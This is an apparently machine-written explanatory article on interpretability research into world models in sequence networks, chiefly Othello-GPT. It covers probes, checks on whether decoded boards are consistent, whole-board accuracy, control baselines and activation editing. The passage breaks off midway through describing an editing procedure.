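# Checking decoded world states for consistency as evidence of world models in neural networks

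## World states, probes and the question of world models

Many neural networks learn from sequences alone, such as lists of game moves, the turns a taxi takes or ordinary text. Each sequence reflects a situation that the network never observes, such as a board with discs on it or a street grid. Researchers can often recover a description of this situation, called the world state, from the intermediate numbers that the network computes. The description has many parts, which obey rules in the real situation. For example, two chess pieces cannot share a square, and a key cannot be in the box and in the drawer at once. Researchers can therefore check whether the recovered description as a whole obeys the same rules. The result bears on a long-running debate over whether such networks build an internal model of the situation or rely on many local regularities that happen to predict well.

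### One Othello position, step by step

In the board game Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 grid. A new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Suppose the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on E4 and D5. Black plays E3, which turns E4 black. White replies at D3, which turns D4 white. Rows 3 to 5 now hold white discs in column D and black discs in column E. The written record of the game so far contains only two symbols, E3 and D3.

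A sequence model is a network trained to predict the next item in such a record. The best-known Othello case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the network design behind today's language models) that Kenneth Li and others built in 2022. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that its training data were 20 million simulated games of legal but aimless moves, with no mention of a board, colours or rules. The network still learned to predict legal moves almost without error. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* gives an error rate of 0.01%, against 93.29% for the untrained network.

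Inside the network, each move becomes a long list of numbers. A stack of layers, eight in Othello-GPT, recomputes that list one layer at a time and mixes in information from earlier moves. The intermediate numbers are called activations. A probe is a separate, much smaller classifier that researchers train to read one variable from the activations, such as whether D4 is black, white or empty. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe adds a further layer of computation, which makes it more powerful. Mitchell points out that the activations might be no more than a compressed copy of the move list, and a strong enough nonlinear probe could work out the board from that copy by itself, so its success would not show that the network had done so. A linear probe is too weak to do this, so its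 success is stronger evidence that the network itself represents the board.

A decoded state combines the outputs of 64 probes, one per square, and nothing in this procedure makes those outputs consistent with one another. After two moves every real board has six discs, four of them on the central squares, so a decoded board with D4 empty must be wrong. A board with five black discs and one white disc can be well formed, with the right number of discs and a full centre, but it is unreachable in a legal game. White starts with two discs, loses one to Black's opening move, then adds one and captures at least one, which leaves White with at least three.

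Researchers can also edit the activations, which here means changing them and watching the output. In the example it is Black's turn, and the legal moves are C2, C3, C4, C5 and C6. Suppose a researcher shifts the activations until the output of the probe for D4 changes from white to black. On the altered board, C4 is no longer legal, but D2 and D6 are. If the network's predictions change in the same way, they depend on whatever the probe was reading. Recall of training games could not explain the match, because no game produces the altered board, which has only two white discs. A collection of narrow rules could explain it, though. For example, the rule "D2 is legal if D3 is white and D4 is black" gives the right answer without representing the whole board.

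### Internal model or local regularities

The argument for internal models is that they help a network predict. The board determines which moves can come next, and thousands of different move lists lead to the same board, so keeping track of the board is an efficient way to predict well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a similar argument about language in a passage that Mitchell quotes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. He says that text is "a projection of the world" and that a network that learns to predict it learns a compressed, usable representation of that world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) more cautiously suggests that next-item prediction over sufficiently diverse data may implicitly produce a mixture of predictive models, and cites Othello-GPT as evidence.

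Sceptics answer that good prediction does not guarantee a world model. According to *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026), a network can assign high probability to the right sequences without modelling how one state turns into the next, and any resemblance to a world model in narrow, well-covered domains remains fragile. Studies of a network's internals support the objection more strongly. In 2024 a group of student researchers examined single neurons in Othello-GPT and found rules such as this one, which Mitchell quotes: if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is often right but sometimes wrong. The students conjectured that many such heuristics, some of them contradictory, combine to produce a nearly perfect board. Quanta Magazine likened the search for a world model to looking for a whole elephant and finding only unconnected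 pieces.

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a network has a world model. A program that looks up every tic-tac-toe sequence in a table would predict the next board perfectly, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Conversely, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue in *World Modeling in Transformers* that a network can represent a street map accurately and still produce illegal turns, because it sometimes loses track of its position on the map.

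Several authors reject the choice between the two pictures. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a hierarchy of mechanisms, from memorised fragments to compact general procedures, and expect a single network to use several levels at once. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that deep networks often contain real models of their domain, but in pieces that are each reliable in their own region and only loosely unified. Part of the disagreement also disappears if we separate how the early layers compute the board from whether the later layers rely on it. The early layers could use many narrow rules to work out the state of each square, and the later layers could still use the result as a board.

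Checking whether the decoded squares form a possible board gives some evidence about how the network computes them. If separate rules fill in separate squares, their mistakes should tend to produce boards that no game could reach. A single procedure that follows the game but misreads one capture should more often produce a legal board from a slightly different game. These are tendencies at most, because separate rules can be accurate enough to produce no detectable inconsistency.

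### Decodability, correspondence and use

Authors mean different things by "world model". Jacob Andreas of MIT arranged these meanings on a scale, which Mitchell illustrates with the solar system. A lookup table stores fixed answers, a map shows where the planets are, an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar system) shows how they move, and a simulator also answers questions such as how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. Most of the evidence from decoded states concerns the middle of this scale. Three standards recur in the literature: researchers can decode the state, its structure corresponds to that of the domain, and the network uses that structure.

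Li and colleagues give decodability a precise form. Let w be a state of the world, here a game in progress, and let α be the process that turns it into data, here the writing down of moves. The early part of the network, f₁, turns the data into activations. These activations contain a world model if some simple function g satisfies

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world, such as the contents of the 64 squares. Put plainly, reading the board out of the activations gives the same result as looking at the board. The function g is usually a linear probe. The word "simple" does much of the work, because with no limit on g almost any network that preserves its input would qualify.

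Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no comparably simple function extracts it directly from the input. In Othello, a square is occupied exactly when it is central or its name appears in the move list, so a probe that finds occupied squares shows little. A probe that finds the colour of each disc shows more, because the colour depends on every later capture. A world model is "emergent" if no simple function recovers it from the output either, since otherwise the training task almost forces the network to contain it. It is "causal" if its value predicts some aspect of the network's output, and "local" if these conditions hold only for some inputs. Li and colleagues expect general-purpose systems to have local world models at most. They do not require the network to simulate the effects of actions, and they call their own criteria relatively weak.

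If the equation held exactly, every decoded board would be consistent, because real boards are always legal. But Li and colleagues accept approximate equality, and add that a network which meets the definition only approximately may be mixing a world model with heuristics. When equality is only approximate, consistency has to be checked separately, because two decoded boards may each have three wrong squares while one is a legal position and the other is impossible.

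Correspondence has a longer history in philosophy. An internal structure corresponds to an external one if their elements can be paired in a way that preserves the relations among them. The standard example is the place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell fires when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots tend to fire together, so the pattern of joint firing mirrors the layout of the surroundings. The internal and external relations can differ in kind, so closeness between two lists of activations could mirror distance along a street. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) includes theories based on this mirroring among the leading theories of representation, alongside those based on carrying information and causing behaviour, and argues that language models meet many of their criteria.

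Correspondences are easy to find, because nearly any structure matches any other if there is enough freedom in how to pair their elements. Nicholas Shea therefore argued in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that a correspondence helps to determine what a state represents only if the system uses it. For example, neurons may differ slightly in hue, and under some pairing the order of their hues may match an order of things in the environment. But no process in the brain responds to hue, so this match does not help to determine what the neurons represent.

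Probes face the same difficulty, because decoding a world state from a network does not show that the network represents it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, give the example of block letters thrown into a pond. The right apparatus might reconstruct the word from the ripples, but the pond would still represent nothing. Editing the network's internal states is therefore important, because it can test whether the network uses the decoded information. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides use into two tests. Causal sensitivity means that later processing responds to the internal relations in question. Success relevance means that the system does its task better the more closely those relations match the particular external structure.

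Success relevance matters most for language, where words and world have overlapping structure. Names of similar colours occur in similar contexts, so activations that resemble the space of colours may track only how people use the words. Williams proposes adjusting the activations towards the real-world structure and, separately, towards the word statistics, then comparing the effects in cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", its capital. What counts as success also depends on training. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people noticed, a purely predictive language model that still answered "Warsaw" would count as successful. Othello is a clearer case, since the legal continuations depend only on the board and whose turn it is.

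There is less agreement about whether a representation must be capable of error. Harding's 2023 criteria require that it can misrepresent, so that its errors can explain the system's failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses these criteria but drops this requirement, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. When a decoded board is wrong, researchers can test for Harding's requirement by checking whether the network goes on to make a move that would be legal on that wrong board.

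### Which constraints apply where

The nearest philosophical precedent for checking a decoded state as a whole is *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), which sets four standards for a belief-like state in a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Coherence requires that decoded beliefs be logically consistent, or that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. It can be checked without knowing which beliefs are true. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a model's confidence in the two options should add up to one.

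Checking coherence can expose a bad probe. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that scored over 80% at separating true from false statements about common facts. Accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences, which showed that the probes had not found truth. Passing the check proves much less than failing it, because many properties besides truth are coherent, such as "most Westerners believe this". Similarly, a set of board probes that always reported the position one move earlier would produce a legal but incorrect board every time.

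Text about objects has consistency rules, as the other domains do. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes probes that label each proposition about a small scene as true, false or undetermined. For the labels to be consistent, "the chest contains the key" must be false if "the chest is empty" is true.

| Domain | What researchers decode | What has to hold jointly |
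|---|---|---|
| Othello | Colour or emptiness of each square | Full central squares; four more discs than moves played; some legal game reaches the board |
| Chess | Piece on each square | One king per side; at most eight pawns per side; some legal game reaches the board |
| Manhattan taxi routes | Current intersection and the streets leaving it | Streets fit a flat map, with plausible lengths and directions |
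| Geography and physics | Coordinates, forces | Distances agree with a single map; quantities obey the law that links them |
| Entities in text | Location or holder of each object | One location per object; nothing inside an empty container |
| Belief states | Probability of each hidden possibility | No negative values; a sum of one; updates that follow Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities on new evidence |

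Some of these constraints hold whatever the network has learned, because the probe's design guarantees them. A probe that labels each square as either black, white or empty can never put two discs on one square, and a probe whose last step normalizes its outputs always gives probabilities that sum to one. Evidence about the network has to come from constraints that the probe's outputs could violate, such as those on the number of discs on the board or on how probabilities change after a new observation.

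## Scoring a decoded state as a whole

Researchers usually score a set of probes by the share of individual variables the probes read correctly. This share is a poor guide to how often the whole decoded state is right. It also doesn't show whether the wrong states are at least possible.

### From squares to boards

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, decoded boards from Othello-GPT with nonlinear probes that misread 1.7% of squares at the best layer. An Othello board has 64 squares, so the average decoded board contained 64 × 0.017, or about 1.1, wrong squares. The share of boards without any mistake depends on how the errors fall. If errors are independent and equally likely on every square, that share is

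0.983⁶⁴ ≈ 0.33

If the errors instead spread out as evenly as possible, no board is perfect. If they are concentrated in as few boards as possible, 1.7% of boards are wrong on all 64 squares and the other 98.3% are perfect. If every faulty board had five wrong squares, about 78% of boards would be perfect. In general, when a state has n parts and the probes misread a share p of them, the share of perfect states lies between 1 − np (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − p.

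A lower error rate per square narrows the possible range for the share of boards decoded perfectly. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) decoded 99.4% of Othello squares correctly with a linear probe. Between 62% and 99.4% of the decoded boards must then be perfect, and the share would be 68% if errors on different squares were independent.

How much errors cluster varies between systems. The system in *R-CNN-Based Chess Position Recognition* (2026), which reads chess positions from images, gets 99.57% of squares right. It gets 76.61% of whole boards right, almost exactly the share that independent errors would give. Another program, Chesscog, averages 0.15 wrong squares per board and gets 93.86% of boards right, compared with the 86% expected if its errors were independent. Chesscog makes at most one mistake on 99.71% of boards, so more than half of its wrong squares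 must be on the other 0.3%, at about 30 per board.

In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks to output the complete chess position after every move. Each position has 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for facts such as whose turn it is and who may still castle. These networks output the state without a probe, but the same arithmetic applies. The table includes a transformer and two recurrent networks, which update a running memory move by move.

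| System and test | Correct parts | Fully correct states | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-CNN system, chess images | 99.57% | 76.61% | 76% |
| Chesscog, chess images | 99.77% | 93.86% | 86% |
| Small recurrent network, human games | 98.22% | 41.23% | 26% |
| Larger recurrent network, random games | 99.45% | 70.85% | 66% |
| Transformer, random games | 99.33% | 72.93% | 60% |

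In the last two rows, the recurrent network gets more labels right than the transformer but fewer whole positions, so accuracy per part can rank two networks in the wrong order. Scoring whole games is stricter still. The random games average about 330 moves, counting each player's moves separately, and the transformer tracked only 4.87% of the games correctly from start to finish.

Few studies of probes report whole-state scores. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* reports them for a test on instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. Probes on two language models, T5 and BART, recovered the contents of individual beakers about equally well, at 75.5% and 75.0%, but they recovered all the beakers at once in 14.3% of cases for T5 and 7.6% for BART. In another test, which used text adventures, a baseline that always guessed each object's most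 common final state got 81.8% of objects and 1.8% of whole states right. Probes on a randomly initialised network did worse on objects, at 74.5%, but better on whole states, at 11.3%.

### Possible boards and reachable boards

Unlike an exact-match score, a consistency check doesn't require the true state, only the rules and, for some constraints, the number of moves so far. Although some of the checks are simple, published figures for how often decoded boards break the rules are even harder to find than whole-state scores.

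Three constraints are easy to check in Othello. The number of discs must equal four plus the number of discs played. The four central squares must be full, because they start full and discs never leave the board. The occupied squares must form one connected group, counting diagonal neighbours, because every new disc lands next to a disc it captures. The disc count alone is enough to detect a set of probes that always lags one move behind the game.

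The two-move position from the earlier example has white discs on D3, D4 and D5 and black discs on E3, E4 and E5. Suppose the probe for D4 wrongly returns black and all the others are right. The decoded board passes all three checks because it has six discs, a full centre and a single connected group. It is still unreachable, because it has only two white discs. All 64 ways of colouring these six discs pass the checks, but only one is reachable. Black cannot open at D3, where there is nothing to capture, so the moves must be E3 and then D3, which determine the colour of every disc.

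The checks are weak because they test only which squares are occupied, and the occupied squares can be worked out from the move list. A readout that copied them from the list and chose every colour at random would pass every time.

To prove that a board is reachable, a researcher must find a legal game that ends in it. There are only 12 possible games after two moves, but the number grows so fast that exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. Researchers can instead test conditions that every reachable board must meet, but these tests can only rule boards out. Li and colleagues made the same distinction between reachable and unreachable boards in their 2022 editing experiments, which used 1,000 "natural" cases that legal play can reach and 1,000 "unnatural" cases that it cannot.

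An illegal move is a different failure from an impossible decoded board. Cao and colleagues sort illegal Othello moves into moves onto an occupied square, moves that capture nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. A network could make any of these moves while its decoded board is correct, or make a legal move while its decoded board is impossible.

Other constraints link one decoded board to another. If we apply the next recorded move to a decoded board, the result should match the next decoded board. Two move orders that lead to the same position should also give the same decoded board. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly require that a language model's degree of belief in a claim stay the same when the claim is reworded.

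### Which errors are informative

Because real boards are always legal, perfect probes pass every check, so consistency adds evidence only on the boards that the probes get wrong. If a share a of decoded boards is exactly right and a share c is consistent, then the share of wrong boards that are consistent is

(c − a) / (1 − a)

Two sets of probes can produce consistent boards equally often but differ in how often their wrong boards are consistent. Suppose 90% of the boards from each set are consistent. If one set gets the whole board right 90% of the time, none of its wrong boards are consistent, whereas if the other does so only 60% of the time, three quarters of its wrong boards are. To interpret that share, a researcher still needs a comparison, such as how often boards stay consistent after the researcher randomly changes as many squares as the probes got wrong.

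Decoded boards are wrong most often when the input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Walker and Lyons's largest networks got 99.95% to 99.99% of positions right in human games, which leaves almost no errors to examine. In long games of random legal moves, the same networks got between 61% and 81% right. When they cut the random games to the lengths of human ones, the scores rose to between 96.6% and 99.0%, so much of the difficulty came from length. Cao and colleagues argue more broadly for such tests because a network can predict legal moves and represent the board almost perfectly on familiar games while relying on memorised statistics of its training sequences.

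After an edit to one square, the decoded board no longer follows from the recorded moves. Edits therefore also test whether the rest of the board and the network's next prediction fit the change, which the accuracy of the original probes does not guarantee.

Decoding errors can also differ in structure. Suppose the probes decode the two-move game as if White had replied at F3 instead of D3. The decoded board then has white discs on D5, E4 and F3 and black discs on D4, E3 and E5. Four squares are wrong (D3, D4, E4 and F3), yet the board is legal, and the errors fit a single misread move. The earlier board is impossible, but it scores higher on accuracy per square because only D4 is wrong, which fits a slip in a single square.

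The same distinction arises in software that reads handwritten chess scoresheets. Trippen (2026), in *Zugwise*, calls a misreading "loud" if it produces an illegal move and "silent" if it produces a legal but wrong one. A legality check catches only the loud errors. After a silent error, the software interprets every later move on a wrong board, and the mistake may surface only several moves later, when a correctly read move appears illegal. Silent errors are the more harmful kind for someone archiving games, but they are also the more interesting kind in the study of world models, because they are the errors that a rule-following process would make.

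An impossible decoded board does not prove that the network lacks a coherent representation of the position, because decoding each square separately can introduce the contradiction. Koller, Fürnkranz and Bertram (2026), in *REPAIR*, trained a network to fill in missing chess positions. In one example, White moves one knight to f3 and the other to d2, and the missing position falls between the two moves. The surrounding positions are consistent with either knight moving first, and the network gives the two possibilities equal probability. That is a sensible answer, but choosing the likelier content of each square separately, with ties broken at random, could produce a board with no white knights or with four.

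Researchers can also grade violations instead of counting them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities that language models assign to related statements with the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability. Exact coherence was rare, but most sets needed only modest adjustments. The equivalent measure for a board is the smallest number of squares that must change to make it reachable. This number cannot exceed the number of wrong squares, since correcting them all gives the true board, so a low value means little when the probes make few errors. A large gap between the two numbers is more informative, as with the F3 board, which has four wrong squares but needs no changes.

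### Consistency that comes from the readout

A decoded state can also be consistent because of the decoding method. A nonlinear probe strong enough to work out the board from the move list would always return a legal board, even if the network had never computed one.

A decoder that permits only legal states has the same effect. Trippen describes a commercial scoresheet service that takes both players' records and returns a complete legal game, even where that game matches neither record's most likely readings. The service appears to search for a legal game, so its result can be legal without being the game the players played. Training can build in consistency too. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes training probes for language models with an objective that penalises incoherent probabilities. Low incoherence on the training statements would then partly reflect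 the objective. A probe can also easily be coherent without being informative, for example by giving every statement and its negation a probability of 50%, so the proposal also rewards decisive answers.

Separate probes avoid this problem. According to *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), the usual decoder for chess is a linear probe that classifies each of the 64 squares independently as empty or as one of 12 kinds of piece. A middle course is to give the probes a shared structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) contrasts a "bag of linear probes" with the structure of Othello, where square and colour are distinct concepts that a probe can represent separately. Cao and colleagues fitted a probe of this type that used 58% as many parameters as the separate probes and read 99.2% of squares correctly.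 The shared structure does not enforce any rule of the game, so the decoded boards can still be impossible.

Finally, easy features of the input can produce consistent states. In the beaker experiment, one baseline always returned the initial contents. Every state it produced was possible, and it got 62.7% of individual beakers right, but it never got a whole state right. Similarly, Koller and colleagues note that guessing "empty" everywhere on a chessboard gets half of all squares right. Researchers can test for this by leaving the easy squares out of the score. When *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) excluded blank squares and the initial board from the score of a linear probe, the probe's F1, which combines missed and false detections into one number, fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

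### Controls and headroom

The simplest control is to train the same probes on a randomly initialised network. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activations still carry some information about the moves. In the 2022 Othello study by Li and colleagues, nonlinear probes misread about 26% of squares on the random network, against 1.7% on the trained one. The contrast can be much sharper for whole states. In the beaker experiment, probes decoded 64.9% of beakers correctly on the random network and 75.5% on T5, but they decoded only 0.4% of whole states correctly on the random network, against 14.3% on T5.

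A control task tests how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label words by part of speech. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn these labels only by memorising them. They call the gap between real and control accuracy "selectivity". A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points, so its success on the real labels owes less to memorisation.

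The random labels should preserve any shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether probes merely detect how far along a chain of reasoning a state lies. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position in the chain. For Othello, a similar control would pair each set of activations with the board from another game after the same number of moves.

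*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels comes only from the probe. It replaces the separate probe with a trained prompt to the language model itself. This method scored 74.48% on random labels, even though other tests in the paper suggested that the prompt was the least able to learn a task by itself. The activations may therefore contain information that helps with random labels too.

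Neither control measures how much of the answer simple features of the input give away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this with a floor, the score that a readout can reach from a chosen set of simple features without using the network. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the headroom is the gap between the two. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

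U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 when the probe does no better than the simple features and 1 when it recovers everything the input allows. Garg gives an example from a network trained on gene activity in single cells. On one dataset, a probe scored 0.81 and the simple features scored 0.60, so U was 0.57. On another, the probe scored only 0.57, but the simple features scored 0.13, so U was nearly the same, at 0.52.

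The features used by the floor determine what the score tests. For Othello, Garg's strongest floor uses who placed each disc and when but never computes a capture, and it gets about 80% of squares right. For place names, the floor uses only spelling. In the beaker experiment, the no-change baseline can serve as the floor, and the ceiling is 100% because the text fully determines the contents of every beaker. With these bounds, the probe on T5 recovers 34% of the headroom for single beakers but only 14% for whole states.

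The formula also helps to interpret a fall in probe scores out of distribution. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several noisy studies into one estimate, then tested them on noisier studies. The score of a probe for the total precision of the evidence fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and U rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. The lower ceiling can therefore explain the fall in the score without any deterioration in the network's representation. This explanation cannot apply to board games, because the moves always determine the board and the ceiling stays at 1.

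U becomes unreliable when the headroom is small. In one set of conversations, wording alone predicted users' age, gender, education and social status with 92% to 98% accuracy, and differences of a few points between probe and floor produced values of U from −1.17 to 0.27. U is also too high if either the floor or the ceiling is estimated too low.

The same reasoning applies to consistency rates. The three simple Othello checks leave no headroom because copying the occupied squares is enough to pass them, but checks that depend on disc colours do.

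## Othello: reading and editing the board inside the model

Othello is hard to follow from the moves alone, because a capture can flip discs on the far side of the board and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

### Training Othello-GPT

Each layer of Othello-GPT represents every move as a list of 512 numbers. The vocabulary has 60 symbols, one for each square where players can place a disc, and nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained one version on random games and another on about 112,000 games between expert players. The expert-game version's top prediction on new games was illegal 5.17% of the time, against 0.01% for the random-game version. It also predicts less consistently across move orders that lead to the same board.

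To test whether the network had memorised games, "Emergent World Representations" trained it again on random games that never began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network can continue a sequence legally without having seen it in training. But some boards from the missing games also arise after other openings, so although the test rules out recall of move sequences, the network could still be recalling boards.

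The 0.01% figure covers only the network's top prediction. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves grows during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. The network also makes more errors after a skipped turn. A player with no legal move has to pass, but the move list doesn't mark the pass, so the network must infer from the position whose turn it is. In 1,000 new random games, Garg found that the top prediction was legal 99.94% of the time overall and 98.67% after a pass.

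### Why "mine" and "theirs" work better than black and white

Li and colleagues trained their probes to label each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabeled at least 20.4% of squares in the network trained on random games, not much better than the 26.7% they mislabeled in an untrained one. Nonlinear probes mislabeled only 1.7%, so they concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. However, the nonlinear probes might have been computing part of the board state themselves.

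Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels were the problem. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent (later papers say "theirs"). A white disc on D4 is then "mine" when White is to move and "yours" when Black is. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75.0% for one using the black and white labels.

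A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. If we write black as +1 and white as −1, then

colour = m × t

A linear probe can compute weighted sums of m and t, but not their product. If the activations hold m and t separately, the probe can read "mine" and "yours" easily and still fail on black and white. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which would explain its success with the original labels.

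The relative labels also suit the game because the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player. A network that represents discs as "mine" and "yours" can therefore use one rule for both players. The first linear probes scored low because of the labels the researchers chose, and a failed readout in another domain could have the same cause.

With an accuracy of 99.6% per square, the probes read between 74% and 99.6% of whole boards correctly. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly. Later in games, the probes more often failed to read the whole board correctly at any layer. From about move 30, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. This pattern persisted when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that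 made each move legal.

They suggest two explanations. Late in the game, most of the remaining empty squares may be legal moves, so the network could predict well without a complete board. Alternatively, it may struggle to compute the board and rely on simpler cues. They did not check whether the faulty boards were possible positions, which would help show what kind of errors these are.

Li and colleagues also found that their nonlinear probes decoded a square most accurately when it had been in its current state for a while, and less accurately soon after a change or after a very long time. Recent changes are a likely source of impossible boards. A single move often turns several discs, and if the probes decoded the new state of some of those squares but the old state of others, the resulting board would combine positions from before and after the move.

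### How much the probes add to disc placement

Many discs still have the colour they started with, so a readout can get many squares right without computing any captures. Garg built three such readouts, each with more information than the last. The first used only the move number and the position of the square, and got 62% of squares right. Adding information about the last four moves raised this to 66%. The third is the disc-placement floor mentioned earlier, which in effect uses the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. It got about 80% of all squares right, and about 65% of the occupied ones.

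The table compares probes on Othello-GPT with this floor. The ceiling is 100%.

| Labels | Probe | Squares correct | Floor | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 74% | 80% | −30% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 89% | 80% | 45% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 99% | 81% | 92% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Nonlinear | 98% | 81% | 92% |

The linear black/white probe does worse than the readout that ignores captures, so disc placement alone can explain its success. Garg confirmed this by giving a linear probe both the placement information and the network's activations. With black and white labels, the activations did not improve accuracy, which was 76.8% without them and 76.7% with them. With "mine" and "theirs" labels, they raised it from 80.8% to 98.9%. The activations therefore contain the results of captures, but a linear probe can read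 those results only as "mine" and "theirs".

The 45% for the nonlinear probe is probably too low, because Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than in the original study. With the 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported and the same floor, the nonlinear probe also recovers about 92% of the headroom.

A more serious limitation is that the floor includes no approximate rules for captures. A readout that guessed captures from a few neighbouring squares would score above 80%, which would narrow the gap to the observed 92%. The 92% is good evidence that the network tracks captures, but we can't tell from it whether the network uses one general procedure or many local rules.

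### How the network arranges the squares

Separate linear probes for 64 squares and three labels give 192 directions in the space of activations, with no indication of how these directions relate to one another. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) used a probe that splits each direction into a part for the square and a part for the label. The probe turns the activations into a matrix B and gives each combination of a square s and a label c the score

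score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

Here rₛ is a list of numbers for the square and f_c is a list for the label. Both stay fixed after training, and only B changes with the position. The probe assigns each square the label with the highest score. All 64 squares share the same list for "mine", whereas using a separate probe for each square would mean learning it 64 times.

This probe, with 52 numbers per square and two per label, was about as accurate and compact as the similar one that Cao and colleagues fitted. Compressing the separate probes to the same size by a standard method reduced their accuracy from 99% to 85%, so simple compression does not explain how this probe manages with fewer parameters.

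The lists for the squares also reflect the layout of the board, which the network never saw. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours in this space were its actual neighbours on the board, and most of the others lay on the same row, column or diagonal. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their lists were. Part of this could come from the game itself, because nearby discs tend to have related colours. The same kind of probe, trained on real boards encoded with random numbers instead of Othello-GPT's activations, gave a figure of 24%, which fell to 3% when the colours of the discs were also randomised. The geometry beyond that 24% seems to come from the network.

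Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT stores squares and colours separately or multiplies them together in this way. With 64 numbers per square, their probe is just the separate linear probes written in another form. Their result shows that the board's directions have a shared structure, but not whether the network uses it.

Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) also wanted evidence about the overall arrangement, and they worried that probes can pick up accidental correlations. They trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

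Yuan and Søgaard then compared the models in pairs. They fitted a linear map from the first model's final-layer activations to the second's and measured how closely the mapped activations matched the second model's. The similarity ranged from 69% to 97%, which they consider stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probe results.

This conclusion is hard to accept, because the method compares the models only with one another and never with the true board. Two models that both stored the move list, or relied on the same shortcuts, could also match closely. The comparison includes no untrained models, which would show how much similarity to expect without learning. It also uses versions of the models trained on only 20,000 games, which still chose illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time on random games. Models can therefore score high on similarity without having learned the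 rules accurately.

### Changing one square

Even an accurate probe may read information that the network doesn't use. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found a clear case of this in a one-layer version of Othello-GPT. Linear probes read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of larger networks, but editing that board did not change the predicted moves as it should have. In a four-layer network, edits worked about as well as in the eight-layer one.

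The editing method of Li and colleagues reverses the way they trained the probe. In training, the activations stay fixed and the probe changes until it gives the right answer. In an edit, the probe stays fixed and the activations change until it gives a different answer. Take the position after E3 and D3, with a white disc on D4 that the researcher wants to turn black:

1. Run the network on the two moves up to a chosen layer, and take the activations x for the latest move.
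2. Measure how far the probe's output is from the desired board, with black on D4. Call this distance L.
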